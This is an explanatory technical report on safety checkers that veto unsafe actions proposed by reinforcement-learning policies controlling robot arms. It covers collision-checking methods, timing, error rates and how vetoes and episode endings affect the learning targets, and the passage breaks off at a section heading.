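# Motion-planner vetoes in reinforcement learning on robot arms: rejecting unsafe actions and ending the episode

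## The learning arm and the program that checks it

A motion-planner veto is a safeguard for robot arms that learn by trial and error. The learning program proposes a movement, a second program checks whether the arm can make it without hitting anything, and the command goes to the motors only if the movement passes. In the simplest version, a refusal also ends the attempt and penalizes the learning program. Engineers want this safeguard because an untrained program moves the arm more or less at random, and a heavy arm moving that way can damage itself or the table, or injure someone.

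### The arm as a point

A typical research arm has six or seven joints. In *Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, Orthey, Chamzas and Kavraki (2023) compared planning programs on several robots, including the six-joint UR5 and the seven-joint Franka Emika. An arm's configuration is the list of all its joint angles, which determines where every part of the arm is, including the elbow.

For a seven-joint arm that makes seven numbers, so the whole arm becomes a single point in a seven-dimensional space and a movement becomes a curve. Obstacles become regions that the point has to keep out of. Let $A(q)$ stand for the space that the robot fills in configuration $q$, and $O$ for the space that the obstacles fill. LaValle (2020), in *Obstacle region for a rigid body*, defines the obstacle region as

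$$C_{obs} = \{\, q \in C \mid A(q) \cap O \neq \emptyset \,\}$$

which is to say every configuration in which some part of the robot overlaps or touches an obstacle. Whatever remains is the free space. An arm needs two additions to this. Its links can hit one another, and Jurgenson, Sudry and colleagues (2024), in *RoboArm-NMP*, a simulated test environment for a seven-joint arm, count that as a collision too. And each joint turns only so far. Often a program can test this joint by joint, as Orthey and colleagues note, but sometimes a cable along the arm makes the limits of several joints depend on each other.

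In LaValle's definition of free space, the robot can come arbitrarily close to an obstacle, which he admits "may be nonsense in practical robotics". Practical checks can require a minimum distance instead.

Computing the full shape of a seven-joint arm's free space is usually impractical, but testing a single configuration is easy. A program calculates where the links are from the joint angles (forward kinematics) and checks whether they overlap with anything in the scene. The rest of this report relies on this difference in difficulty.

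### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the learned function that turns what the robot observes into an action. For an arm, the observation might be the joint angles plus a camera image, and the action might be a target configuration or a change in joint angles. *Harnessing Reinforcement Learning for Neural Motion Planning* (2019) uses a change in joint angles, so the next configuration is the current one plus the action, $c_{t+1} = c_t + a_t$.

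The arm's actions are continuous. The policy outputs six or seven real numbers at every step, so a program can't list every possible action in advance and remove the unsafe ones. The program has to check each action as the policy proposes it.

After each action the learner receives a reward, a number that the engineer has defined: positive when the plug is in the socket, say, and negative for a collision. A run of steps from a starting position to some end is an episode. In the 2019 setup just mentioned, an episode ends when the arm hits an obstacle or reaches its goal. In the standard account, as Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives it, training aims to maximise the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

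$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, usually a little below 1. In Murphy's example $\gamma$ is 0.99, and a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so reaching it sooner is better. Lowering $\gamma$ shortens the horizon quickly. With $\gamma$ at 0.95 and steps of a tenth of a second, Murphy puts the horizon at about two seconds. A collision three seconds ahead then counts about a fifth as much as an immediate one.

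The value function gives the discounted sum of future rewards that the learner can expect from each state if it follows its policy. All rewards after a terminal state count as zero.

Exploration is the dangerous part of learning. A learner finds out that another action is better only by trying it, and with continuous actions the usual way to try things is to add random noise to the policy's output. Drawing on their own work with physical robots, Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) warn in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that noise chosen independently at each step makes the motion jerky enough to damage gearboxes and actuators. This can happen even if the arm touches nothing. *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors* (2021) points out that a humanoid robot's two arms are likely to collide if they move randomly,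 and that overloading a joint can also damage a robot.

Random noise is also a poor way to search. Jurgenson and colleagues found it ineffective when the arm must pass through a long, narrow part of the free space and earns a reward only at the end. Early in training, the arm therefore takes large risks and gains rather little information from them.

Researchers were already confining exploration to acceptable motions in 1993. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Motion Planning*, Singh, Barto and colleagues had a simulated mobile robot learn only how to mix two existing controllers, both designed to avoid walls. An unrestricted learner needed more than 20,000 trials to match the restricted learner's performance after 100, and it crashed more than 200 times, though its final solution was 6% better.

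### Why put a planner between the policy and the motors

A motion planner is a program that searches the free space for a path from one configuration to another. Planners commonly sample random configurations, discard those in collision, and join neighbouring ones with short segments, which they also check for collisions, until a chain of segments connects the start to the goal.

According to Ibarz and colleagues, planning and classical control are enough when there is a model of how actions change the world, and reinforcement learning is needed when there isn't. An arm at work usually faces both situations at once. The engineer knows the lengths and shapes of the links before training starts and can measure the table. It is much harder to model how a USB plug behaves when it catches the rim of the socket, and people now train arms on real hardware to handle this sort of thing, as Shithil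 and Liu (2026) did with a Franka arm in *SEVI*. It therefore seems sensible to leave the task to the learner and the geometry to a program that already has it.

Ibarz and colleagues describe a simple version of this check, used on robots that learned to grasp objects in a bin. The system drew candidate actions at random and used a geometric model of the robot and its surroundings to reject any that left the volume above the bin or broke a kinematic or geometric constraint. The same method could limit the arm's speed. They acknowledge that the model did not contain the objects in the bin, which the robot was supposed to touch, so a force sensor at the end of the arm had to stop the motion on impact.

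In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed roughly 150 methods for judging robot behaviour. They found that rule-based checks are repeatable and take little computation once the program has the state information it needs, and that they can carry formal guarantees. But those guarantees hold only as far as the rules, the state estimates and the assumptions about the robot's dynamics fit the real situation. For example, if someone puts a cup on the table after the planner's map was made, the planner will approve a movement that hits the cup.

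### Propose, check, execute or veto, record, learn

The checker is the program that tests an action before the arm executes it. It can be a full motion planner, a collision test, a joint-limit test or some combination of these. When the checker rejects an action, the rejection is called a veto. *Learning the Right Abstraction* (2026) contains a small example in which a simulated four-joint arm on a vehicle learns to bring its end to a target point.

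At each step the policy proposes a change in the joint angles. The program adds the change to the current setpoint (the joint angles that the arm is holding) and clips the result to the joint limits. It then takes five configurations along the straight line in joint space from the old setpoint to the new one, computes where the links would be in each, and tests for contact with the ground, the vehicle or another link. If all five are clear, the arm moves. If any fails, the program discards the change, the arm holds its setpoint, and the policy receives a penalty. Either way, the learning algorithm gets a record of the observation, action, reward and next observation, and it uses such records to adjust the policy.

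In that system, a veto uses up a step and the episode continues. *Re4MPC* (2025), which trains a robot that carries an arm, is harsher. If any monitored collision distance falls below a threshold, the training program applies a penalty and resets the environment. This tests the state the robot has reached rather than a proposed action, but the effect on the learner is much the same. A checker can also replace a rejected action with a safe one, in which case it is called a shield. Shithil and Liu do this with a separately trained recovery policy that steers the arm back towards safer states.

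### Infeasible actions and harmful ones

A veto can mean different things. *Combined Task and Motion Planning Via Sketch Decompositions* (2024) distinguishes three ways an arm action can turn out to be impossible: the target is out of reach; the target is within reach, but no collision-free configuration puts the gripper there (searching for one is the inverse-kinematics problem); or such a configuration exists, but the planner finds no path to it before its time runs out. *REAP* (2026), which trains on a simulated Franka arm, combines the last two in one definition: an action is infeasible if the program finds no inverse-kinematics solution or no collision-free path within its planning budget.

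When a planner finds no path, one may still exist. Planners that sample at random will eventually find a path if there is one, but they often cannot prove that there is none. In *REAP*, the planner draws fresh random numbers for each check, and repeating a check changed the verdict in about 1.2% of cases, so some actions judged infeasible would be judged feasible on another check.

A harmful action is one that the arm can carry out and that causes damage by making a link hit another link, an object or a person, such as when the elbow swings into a lamp. Asking for a point a metre beyond the arm's reach is harmless, because the arm cannot carry out the request.

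When the planner finds no path to the target, whether the action is harmful depends partly on what would have carried it out. If the arm follows only paths the planner has found, the action is merely infeasible and the arm stays put. If the motors instead drive in a straight line towards whatever target the policy outputs, the same action may end in a collision. Joint limits are similar, since some controllers clip an excessive command and others might push the joint against its stop.

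The checker should reject both unreachable targets and collisions, so the difference between them matters little for protecting the arm, but it matters more for the learner. If the checker gives no reason for its rejections and they all carry the same penalty, the learner is penalized as much for reaching toward a cup slightly too far away as for a motion that would hit the person holding it, and the two cases look the same in the record.

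A purely geometric test also misses some harmful motions, such as pressing a plug too hard into a socket when the plug is in the right position. Shithil and Liu list excessive contact force among the dangers of training on real robots. In the 2021 work on torque-limited trajectories, a motion counts as safe only if it also stays within torque limits.

### Dead ends

Checking each action for immediate problems is not quite enough, because a series of acceptable actions can lead to a state with no acceptable action left. *Robotic Test Tube Rearrangement Using Combined Reinforcement Learning and Motion Planning* (2024) gives an example. A robot sorts test tubes in a rack, and to lift one it needs room for its fingers beside the tube. A policy can make valid moves until none remain, and the robot then cannot continue the task even though nothing has broken or collided. The training program ends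 the episode at that point and subtracts 20 points, compared with 1 point for a useless move.

A dead end is a state that is not yet a failure but from which every continuation fails or is vetoed. Dead ends are more dangerous for a fast arm, which may be moving towards the table with too little distance left to brake. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* (2024) states the general condition that an action is safe to execute if there is a known continuation that stays safe for ever. Planning for ever is impossible, but bringing the arm to rest often meets the condition, provided that it stops where no moving obstacle will reach it. A checker that looks only at the next configuration does not test whether a safe continuation exists.

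### Three separate questions about safety

Safety here involves three separate questions: whether the arm is safe while it learns, whether the policy itself learns to be safe, and whether the arm is still safe once the checker is removed. People can easily mistake a good answer to one for an answer to the others.

During training, the arm's safety depends on how good the checker is. Shithil and Liu screen every action before execution, using a learned estimate of risk where others use geometry. Their method reduced unsafe events by 13.4% to 57.1% compared with earlier methods that also switch to a recovery policy. Some unsafe events remained, and they offer no formal guarantee of zero violations.

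Their system can also keep the arm safe without the policy learning to act safely. It leaves the task reward unchanged, so the policy receives no direct penalty when the checker overrides a proposal. The policy may learn safer behavior from the safer data, or it may keep proposing bad moves that the checker has to override. *Learning the Right Abstraction* penalizes the policy of its vehicle-mounted arm for each veto, and late in training the checker flagged collisions at a rate well under 1%. This is better evidence that the policy learned to avoid collisions, at least in simulation and among the obstacles it trained with.

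Without the checker, avoiding obstacles becomes the hard part. Jurgenson and colleagues trained policies that reached their goals almost every time when the obstacles stayed fixed. When the obstacles varied between episodes, the best policies did only slightly better than a rule that heads straight for the goal and ignores obstacles. Ibarz and colleagues report that even robots that had passed every safety check in simulation occasionally misbehaved in the real world, and that simple tests still running alongside the trained policy, for problems such as self-collision or excess torque, shut them down.

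## How the checker decides whether a movement is acceptable

When a policy proposes a new configuration for a robot arm, the checker runs a series of tests before the arm moves, usually starting with the fastest, and vetoes the action at the first failure. The checker can mistakenly pass an unsafe action (a false accept) or veto a safe one (a false reject). Designers can usually reduce one kind of error by tolerating more of the other, and the time available for each check limits how far they can reduce both.

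### From joint angles to the position of every link

The joint-limit test comes first because it needs only two comparisons per joint: $q_j^{min} \le q_j \le q_j^{max}$. Some training programs, including the vehicle-mounted arm's, clip the target to the joint limits before the test so that it can't fail. *Distance Field Driven Reinforcement Learning for Reactive and Robust Collision Avoidance* (Ikeshima, Sutjipto and colleagues, 2026) does the same with a Franka arm. The arm's movement may then differ from the policy's output, so the later tests have to use the clipped target.

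If the action is a position and orientation for the hand, the program must first solve the inverse-kinematics problem to get joint angles to test. There are usually several solutions, such as one with the elbow up and one with the elbow down. A seven-joint arm typically has infinitely many, because it can swing its elbow while the hand stays still. Astorquia, Villate-Castillo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Benchmark of Sampling-Based and DRL Motion Planning Methods*, sampled 134,742 hand poses for a six-joint UR3e arm, computed every solution for each, and discarded the configurations in which the arm hit itself or the floor. This left 104,295 poses, a loss of more than a fifth. A checker that computes only one solution per pose will reject more, because it rejects the pose if that solution collides, even when another is clear.

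A configuration that solves the inverse-kinematics problem isn't necessarily safe. *ReVAMP* (2026), a fast planner for arms that must satisfy a constraint such as keeping a tray level, builds the constraint into its inverse kinematics, so every configuration it considers satisfies the constraint. It still has to test each one for collisions and joint limits.

The program then uses forward kinematics to find the position of each link. It starts at the base, turns by the first joint angle, moves along the first link, turns by the second joint angle, and so on to the hand. Small angle errors near the base cause large position errors at the far end. For example, a one-degree error at the shoulder moves a point 0.9 m away by 1.6 cm.

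### Spheres, capsules and meshes

Once the program has placed the links, it tests them for overlap with each other and with the scene. To find self-collisions, it checks pairs of parts, except those that always touch, such as two links on either side of a joint. *cuRoboV2* (Sundaralingam, Murali and Birchfield, 2026) reports 818 pairs for a seven-joint Franka arm and 162,000 for a 48-joint humanoid. The planning package it describes runs on a graphics processor (GPU) and can check for collisions with the scene using a distance field, a three-dimensional grid that stores the distance from each cell to the nearest surface. If part of the arm is represented by a sphere of radius 5 cm and the stored distance at its centre is 4 cm, the sphere is in collision.

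The most exact model of a link is a mesh, a surface made of thousands of small triangles. Spheres and capsules are much quicker to test. A capsule is a cylinder with rounded ends, made up of all the points within a fixed distance of a line segment. Two spheres overlap if the distance between their centres is less than the sum of their radii. For two capsules, the program uses the distance between their line segments instead.

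The simple shapes don't fit the arm exactly. In *Hardware-Accelerated Ray Tracing for Discrete and Continuous Collision Detection on GPUs*, Sui, Sentis and Bylard (2024) modelled a Franka arm with 62 spheres and compared them with a mesh of about 24,000 triangles. About 23% of the spheres' volume lay outside the arm, and about 0.5% of the arm lay outside the spheres. In their collision tests, the sphere model produced 2.79% false rejects and no false accepts. The mesh produced no false rejects and 0.07% false accepts, which they attributed to rounding errors. False rejects are the better kind of mistake for a safety check, but the spheres' extra volume makes it harder for the arm to reach into a shelf.

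Some programs combine a rough model with a more accurate one. *Quick Heuristic Validation of Edges in Dynamic Roadmap Graphs* (2026) approximates the volume the robot moves through with two shapes, one that contains it and one that fits inside it, and does the same for each obstacle. If the robot's outer shape doesn't overlap any obstacle's outer shape, the movement is clear. If the robot's inner shape overlaps an obstacle's inner shape, the movement causes a collision. Otherwise the result is "unknown", and the program can run a finer test only in those cases.

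A safety margin $\rho$ makes the test stricter, so that the arm has to stay more than a minimum distance from every obstacle:

$$d(A(q), O) > \rho$$

*LARC* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a program for checking arm movements, uses a 10 mm margin to allow for errors in the model and in the movement.

### A path test that misses a post

A robot arm can be free of collisions at the start and end of a movement but still hit something in between. Programs usually guard against this with discrete checking, which tests a number of configurations along the movement and works only if they are spaced closely enough.

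Take a straight arm 1 m long and 4 cm in radius that swings on one joint from 0 to 90 degrees. A post 2 cm in radius stands 0.9 m from the joint, at 45 degrees. The arm touches the post when its centre line comes within 4 + 2 = 6 cm of the post's centre. At angle $\theta$ the distance is

$$d(\theta) = 90\ \text{cm} \times \sin|\theta - 45^\circ|$$

The distance is about 64 cm at 0 and at 90 degrees, so both ends of the swing are free. If the checker tests every 10 degrees, its closest tests are at 40 and 50 degrees, where the distance is 90 × sin 5° ≈ 7.8 cm. Every test passes because this is more than 6 cm, and the arm hits the post. If the checker tests every 5 degrees, it also tests at 45 degrees, where the distance is zero, and vetoes the swing.

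The arm overlaps the post only while it is within 3.8 degrees of it, so the window is 7.6 degrees wide. Any even spacing smaller than that must put a test inside the window. A 10-degree spacing finds the post only if a test happens to fall there, as it would have with tests at 5, 15, 25 degrees and so on, which include 45. The window is wider for obstacles closer to the joint. For the same post at half a metre, it is nearly 14 degrees wide, so tests 10 degrees apart would always find the post.

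Adding a 2 cm margin can hide the problem. The required distance becomes 8 cm, so the tests at 40 and 50 degrees fail and the coarse check happens to reject the movement correctly. But if the post were half as thick, the required distance with the same margin would be 7 cm, and the check would miss the collision again.

It is therefore better to base the spacing on how far the arm moves. *A Closed-Form Geometric Retargeting Solver for Upper Body Humanoid Robot Teleoperation* (2026) sets the number of steps by dividing the largest distance between any tracked point's start and end positions by the radius of the capsule at that point. The tip of the example arm ends 141 cm from where it started, which gives 36 steps of 2.5 degrees. But the solver also moves the tracked points in straight lines between those positions, which is accurate only for short movements. Halfway through a 90-degree swing,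 the arm in the model would have shrunk to 71 cm and pass inside the post.

Sui and colleagues measured how the spacing between the configurations checked along a path affects errors for a seven-joint arm. They used exact meshes so that approximated shapes could not cause the errors. With two configurations per path, 19.59% of the results were false accepts. The figure fell to 3.74% with four, 1.07% with eight and 0.27% with sixteen, and was still 0.13% with thirty-two. Most of the reduction came from the first few added configurations.

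In reinforcement learning, movements are often short. Astorquia and colleagues limit each joint to 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) per step, which is less than the window in the example. But when several joints turn the same way, their effects on the hand's position add up. If three parallel joints are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 m from the hand and each turns by 0.1 radians, the hand can move 18 cm in one step, more than twice the thickness of the example arm. So even when a policy takes small steps, the checker needs to test some configurations along the way. The vehicle-mounted arm's checker, for example, tests five configurations at each step.

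### Checking the whole movement

Continuous collision checking covers every moment of a movement. In principle, the program builds the swept volume, which is all the space a link passes through, and tests whether it overlaps the scene. Sui and colleagues note that exact methods take seconds to minutes per swept volume. Practical programs therefore calculate a limit on how far the arm could have moved between two tests.

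*ART-TEB* (2025), a planner for mobile robots, uses one such rule. It accepts a path segment if the maximum distance the robot can move within it is less than the sum of the robot's clearances at the two ends. To touch an obstacle on the way, the robot would have to move at least the first clearance to reach it and at least the second to get from there to the end of the segment. In the example with the post, the arm has 57.6 cm of clearance at 0 degrees and 17.3 cm at 30 degrees, 74.9 cm in total, and its tip travels only 52.4 cm between them. Two distance measurements are therefore enough to accept the first third of the swing. Between 40 and 50 degrees, the clearances total 3.7 cm and the tip travels 17.5 cm, so the rule can't accept that segment and the program has to check it more finely.

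Feng and colleagues do this for arms with six joints. Their program places each link's capsule where the link will be halfway through a time interval, then enlarges it by the furthest that any point on the link could move in half the interval:

$$b_\ell = h \sum_{j} a_{\ell j}\, \bar\omega_j$$

Here $h$ is half the length of the interval, $\bar\omega_j$ is the highest speed of joint $j$ during it, and $a_{\ell j}$ is an upper bound on the distance from that joint's axis to any point on link $\ell$. If the enlarged capsules stay more than 10 mm from every obstacle, the link is safe throughout the interval. Otherwise, the program splits the interval in half and tries again, up to nine times. A single test cleared each whole movement in an open scene, but the program needed many more tests near obstacles.

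They tried it on 160 simulated movements. A separate check at 250 configurations per second found collisions in 21, and their program approved none of those. It also refused 27 (19.4%) of the 139 movements in which the separate check found no collision. Among the 80 movements that came from a motion planner, the refusal rate was 27.5%. Some of these refused movements may have passed within 10 mm of an obstacle, which the separate check did not count as a collision. The rest were refused wrongly because the capsules are oversized and the formula assumes the joints' movements add up in the worst direction.

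Because it refuses those movements, the program can prove that an approved movement keeps the arm far enough from obstacles at every instant. The proof assumes that the capsules contain the links, the obstacles stay still and the arm follows the planned movement. It does not cover collisions between the arm's own links.

Other continuous checks are less strict. Sui and colleagues connect the spheres' positions along a path with straight tubes. With only two configurations per path, this method gave 15.84% false accepts, because a straight tube cuts across the arc that a sphere follows, much like the shrinking arm above. With sixteen configurations, it gave 0.00%. A smooth curve through eight points also gave 0.00% false accepts, with 0.93% false rejects.

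The difference between discrete and continuous checking matters for planners as well as for simple checkers. *Stochastic Neural Signed Swept Volume for Real-time Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) tested paths from RRT-Connect, a common planner that grows search trees from both the start and the goal. All the paths had passed discrete checks, but many failed a check of the continuous movement. *Toward Generalist Neural Motion Planners for Robotic Manipulators* (2026), a survey, describes continuous checking as most suitable for the short connections that such planners make between sampled configurations. These connections are about the size of a learning arm's steps.

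### Speed, acceleration and torque

A path can be clear of obstacles and still be impossible to follow at the required speed. For a policy that sends joint changes at fixed intervals, a joint's average speed is its change in angle divided by the length of the interval. Astorquia and colleagues, who plan the path first and then add its timing, limit the UR3e's joints to about 0.63 radians per second and 0.63 radians per second squared, a tenth of the arm's nominal limits. At that speed, a 0.1-radian step takes at least 0.16 seconds. If the joint starts and ends at rest, the acceleration limit raises the minimum to 0.8 seconds.

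Torque takes more computation, because the torque at each joint depends on the load and on the positions, speeds and accelerations of all the joints. The program in *cuRoboV2* works outwards from the base to find how each link moves, then calculates the force needed to move it. It then works back from the hand, adding up the torque each joint has to supply.

Sundaralingam and colleagues tested planners on 2,600 planning problems for a Franka arm. An earlier version of their planner, which ignored torque, found collision-free movements within the speed and acceleration limits for 99.8% of the problems. When they also checked torque, it solved 97.9% with an empty hand and 77.1% with a 3 kg load. Two planners that sample configurations solved 72% to 75% with the load, while the new version, which includes torque limits in its search, solved 99.7%. A checker that tests only geometry would pass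 many movements that the motors can't perform once the arm picks up something heavy. An arm that can't follow its planned movement may end up somewhere the checker never tested.

Adding the timing can also change the path. Planners often produce straight segments joined at corners, and a second program rounds off the corners. When Feng and colleagues prepared their test movements, four attempts failed a new validity check after this smoothing, although the planner had found a path. MoveIt, a widely used package for planning arm movements, therefore validates the finished movement, as Astorquia and colleagues describe. A checker for a learning arm should likewise test the final movement sent to the motors.

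### A collision test and a planning query

The tests so far check one given movement, whereas a planning query looks for any acceptable movement from the starting configuration to the target. MoveIt converts the target hand pose into a configuration, checks that the starting configuration is within the joint limits and free of collisions, and passes the problem to a planner, which may run thousands of collision tests during its search.

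The right check depends on how the arm carries out the action. If the policy outputs a small joint change and the arm moves straight there, the checker needs to test that movement for collisions. A planning query could find a way around an obstacle and approve an action that would make the arm hit it. If the policy outputs a distant target and the arm follows the planner's path, the checker needs a planning query, because a straight-line check would refuse many targets that the arm could reach by a detour.

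A collision test finishes after a known amount of work, but a sampling-based planner may run out of time even when a path exists. A checker that treats a timeout as a veto will therefore reject some safe actions.

Astorquia and colleagues tested planners on 10,429 pairs of start and goal poses, with a limit of five seconds per pair. RRT-Connect succeeded on 92.86%. Most of the 745 or so failures were probably false rejects, because the pairs came from a dataset of movements that at least one planner had already found. Each failure used the full five seconds, so the published average planning time of 35 ms must leave most of them out. Including them raises the average to about 0.39 seconds.

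A shorter planning time limit saves time but rejects more movements for which a path exists. In *Motions in Microseconds via Vectorized Sampling-Based Planning*, Thomason, Kingston and Kavraki (2023) ran MoveIt on 700 problems for the Franka arm with a limit of five minutes, and it solved all of them. Most runs took well under 50 ms, but one in twenty took more than 63 ms, so a checker with a 50 ms limit would have rejected at least 5% of them. MoveIt also solved every problem for the eight-joint Fetch robot, but a quarter of the runs took longer than 667 ms. Thomason and colleagues suggest that much faster planners could search so thoroughly that a failure would be good evidence that no path exists. This would not be proof, but it would make a veto after a timeout easier to defend.

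### How long the checks take

Their own planner, VAMP, is fast enough to make that plausible. An ordinary processor can apply one instruction to eight numbers at once, and VAMP uses this to test eight configurations together. It spreads the eight along the whole movement instead of taking them in order, because neighbouring configurations tend to be either all clear or all in collision. It also checks one large sphere around each link first, and checks the smaller spheres only if the large one touches something. For the Franka arm, VAMP's median time for a complete plan was 0.04 ms, compared with 16.58 ms for MoveIt on the same computer.

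The following times come from different computers and different problems, so only large differences mean much.

| Task | Source | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Test 4,096 configurations against a detailed scene | Sui and colleagues | 8 ms |
| Check one whole movement continuously | Feng and colleagues | 82 ms (median) |
| Find a path with VAMP | Thomason and colleagues | 0.04 ms (median); 0.43 ms (95th percentile) |
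| Find a path with MoveIt | Thomason and colleagues | 17 ms (median); 63 ms (95th percentile) |
| Plan a timed movement with *cuRoboV2* | Sundaralingam and colleagues | 35 ms; 42 ms with torque limits |
| Find a path with RRT-Connect in MoveIt | Astorquia and colleagues | 35 ms (mean); 5 s on failure |

VAMP finds a path in far less time than Feng and colleagues need to check one, because it tests only separate configurations and their program is written in Python, which is slow for this kind of work. Testing separate configurations means that VAMP could in principle miss a post. *cuRoboV2* also does more than VAMP, since it returns a smooth movement with its timing.

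The required speed of the check depends on which control loop it runs in. A policy that acts ten times a second leaves 100 ms for everything, so any of the typical times in the table would fit, though some only barely. The controllers that drive the motors often run at several hundred to a thousand updates a second. At a thousand, each update has 1 ms, and VAMP is the only complete planner in the table that is fast enough. Usually the veto only has to keep up with the policy, and the problem there is the occasional slow check. A planner that usually takes 35 ms but sometimes takes five seconds needs a cut-off, which causes false rejects.

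In simulation, slow planning doesn't risk a collision, but it does lengthen training. Astorquia and colleagues trained their policy for six million steps. With one planning query per step, run one after another, the queries would take about 58 hours at 35 ms each, or ten minutes at VAMP's average of 0.1 ms. Programs on a GPU can shorten this by handling many queries together, and *Isaac Lab* (2025), a simulator for robot learning, includes the earlier cuRobo planner. For single queries, *VAMP-MR* (2026) notes that sending data to and from the GPU can cancel much of the gain. *VAMP-MR* and *Multi-Robot Motions in Milliseconds* (2026) extend VAMP's approach to several robots at once.

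VAMP's results suggest that an ordinary processor can check the single proposed action a veto requires fast enough, at least when simple shapes describe the scene well enough. A planner that generates and compares many candidate paths may well need dedicated circuits. *RoboGPU* (2026) argues that collision checking needs such circuits to run in real time alongside planners based on neural networks, and proposes a design 13.3 times faster than an ordinary GPU program.

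### Where the verdict goes wrong

Faster computers allow closer spacing and finer shapes, but they don't correct errors in the model of the scene. An object missing from the model, such as a cup that someone has just put on the table, causes false accepts. An object that someone has removed from the scene but not from the model causes false rejects.

Cameras reduce this problem but add other errors. Sundaralingam and colleagues built distance fields of a bedroom from depth images and found that the fields would detect 92.5% or 97.0% of true collisions, depending on the settings. Their fields also treat space that the camera has never seen as free. The checker therefore doesn't reject movements just because they enter unseen space, but it can wrongly accept one that hits an object hidden behind a box. They acknowledge that a single camera covers only part of the scene.

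With each new image, the program also reduces the weight of older observations, which lets it remove objects from the map after they have moved. The reduction is much faster inside the camera's field of view, where the example settings remove about half the weight each time. But a cup hidden behind the arm is still inside the field of view, so the rule as described would probably erase the cup within a second at 15 images per second. Shapes that an engineer has entered by hand don't fade this way.

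Cameras also cause false rejects, because noise can create surfaces that don't exist. The camera also sees the arm, so the program has to remove the arm from each image. Sundaralingam and colleagues report that errors in the depth measurement interfere with this removal. Any part of the arm left in the image would look like an obstacle touching the arm, and the checker would veto almost every movement.

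A carried object changes the shape of the arm. Suppose the example arm were 80 cm long and, with its hand empty, would swing past the post with about 8 cm to spare. If it were holding a screwdriver that stuck out 15 cm, the screwdriver would hit the post. The checker will still accept that swing unless the program adds the screwdriver to the arm's last link when the hand closes. If the program doesn't remove it when the hand opens, the arm will keep avoiding obstacles as if it still held the screwdriver.

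Finally, the checker tests the planned movement, but the real arm lags behind it or overshoots. An error of 0.64 degrees in one joint shifts a point 0.9 m from that joint by about 10 mm, which is enough to use up a 10 mm margin. Errors in several joints can add up, just as their movements do.

A larger margin covers many of these errors, but it can also make the checker reject safe movements. If the camera can be wrong by 1 cm and the arm can be off course by 1.6 cm, the margin has to be at least 2.6 cm. An arm 8 cm thick that reaches through a 12 cm gap has only 2 cm on each side, so the checker will veto every attempt. Without the larger margin, the checker will accept a few unsafe movements, and over a long training run these will lead to collisions. There can't be a margin between the hand and the object it is supposed to grasp, so the engineer has to switch off that part of the test,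 and the checker then doesn't limit how hard the hand presses.

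## What a veto does to the episode and to the learning data

When the checker rejects an action, the arm stays where it is, but the training program still has to either continue or end the episode and give the learner feedback. The design that is simplest to program ends the episode at once. This gives the learner a strong signal to avoid the action, but it also loses any data the learner might have collected later in the episode.

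### The algorithm

A step that ends in a veto goes as follows:

1. The policy proposes an action $a$ in state $s$, and the checker refuses it.
2. The program sends nothing to the motors.
3. The program stores the state, the proposed action and a penalty $R$, and sets an end flag $d$ to 1, meaning that no further reward follows.
4. The arm returns to a starting configuration and a new episode begins.

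The record in step 3 has to contain the action the policy proposed. The arm stood still, but if the program stored "no movement" with the penalty, the policy would learn that standing still is bad. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, face the same problem in a system where a backup policy takes over after each veto. They end the learner's record with the overridden action and leave out whatever the backup policy did.

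They also describe the arrangement formally. The learner trains on a modified version of the task with one extra state, $s_\dagger$, which is absorbing: nothing leads out of it. If $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of state-action pairs that the checker refuses, the reward becomes

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } (s,a) \in \mathcal{I} \\ 0 & \text{if } s = s_\dagger \\ r(s,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

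where $R$ is zero or below. A refused action always leads to $s_\dagger$, and every other action has the same result as in the real task. The physical arm never enters $s_\dagger$, of course. It may be waiting 5 cm from a cup. But the real task and the modified one are identical up to the moment of the veto, so data from the real arm are valid for training on the modified task.

The learner cannot distinguish a veto of this kind from a collision that ends the episode. In *Harnessing Reinforcement Learning for Neural Motion Planning*, Jurgenson and Tamar let a simulated four-joint arm collide with boxes as it moves in a single plane. The arm gets a reward of −0.01 for each step in free space, +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal or collides. If a checker vetoed the colliding movements instead, with $R = -1$, the learner would get the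 same information.

Jurgenson and Tamar trained policies to imitate a planner's collision-free paths, and these policies reached the goal at most 80% of the time in a scene with a single obstacle. They blame the lack of examples at the obstacle's edges, where a policy has to learn what not to do. A veto supplies such examples without the arm touching anything. However, these examples may not help much by themselves, since a standard reinforcement learner that did experience collisions reached the goal only 83% of the time. A better way of updating the policy, which used the known geometry, raised this to 99%.

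### What the end flag changes

The learner keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of each state's value and moves it towards a target after each step:

$$y = r + \gamma\,(1-d)\,V(s')$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. If $d$ is 0, the target includes the estimated value of continuing from $s'$. If $d$ is 1, it is only the immediate reward. Jurgenson and Tamar apply the same rule to values of state-action pairs, adding the next value only when the movement stayed in free space.

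With their rewards and a discount factor of 0.99, a state 11 steps from the goal has a value of 0.81 under a policy that makes no mistakes, and a good action there also has a target of 0.81. If the checker refuses an action the policy proposes, the arm doesn't move, so the next state is the same as the current one and $V(s')$ is still 0.81.

| What the program records after the veto | Target | Shortfall against the good action |
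|---|---|---|
| No penalty, episode continues | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| No penalty, episode ends | 0 | 0.81 |
| Penalty of 1, episode continues | −0.20 | 1.01 |
| Penalty of 1, episode ends | −1 | 1.81 |

If there is no penalty and the episode continues, a refused action is almost as good as the best one. It wastes only one step, so training does little to stop the policy from proposing it. Ending the episode takes away another 0.80, because the learner misses the goal it was about to reach.

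The further the learner is from the goal, the less it loses when the episode ends. At 70 steps from the goal, the negative step rewards cancel out the discounted reward for arriving, so the state is worth about zero and ending the episode deters nothing. Beyond that, the value is negative, and ending the episode spares the learner some negative rewards. Training episodes in Jurgenson and Tamar's system contain hundreds of steps, so this case is not rare. Far from the goal, the deterrent therefore has to come from the size of the penalty.

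### Running out of time is different

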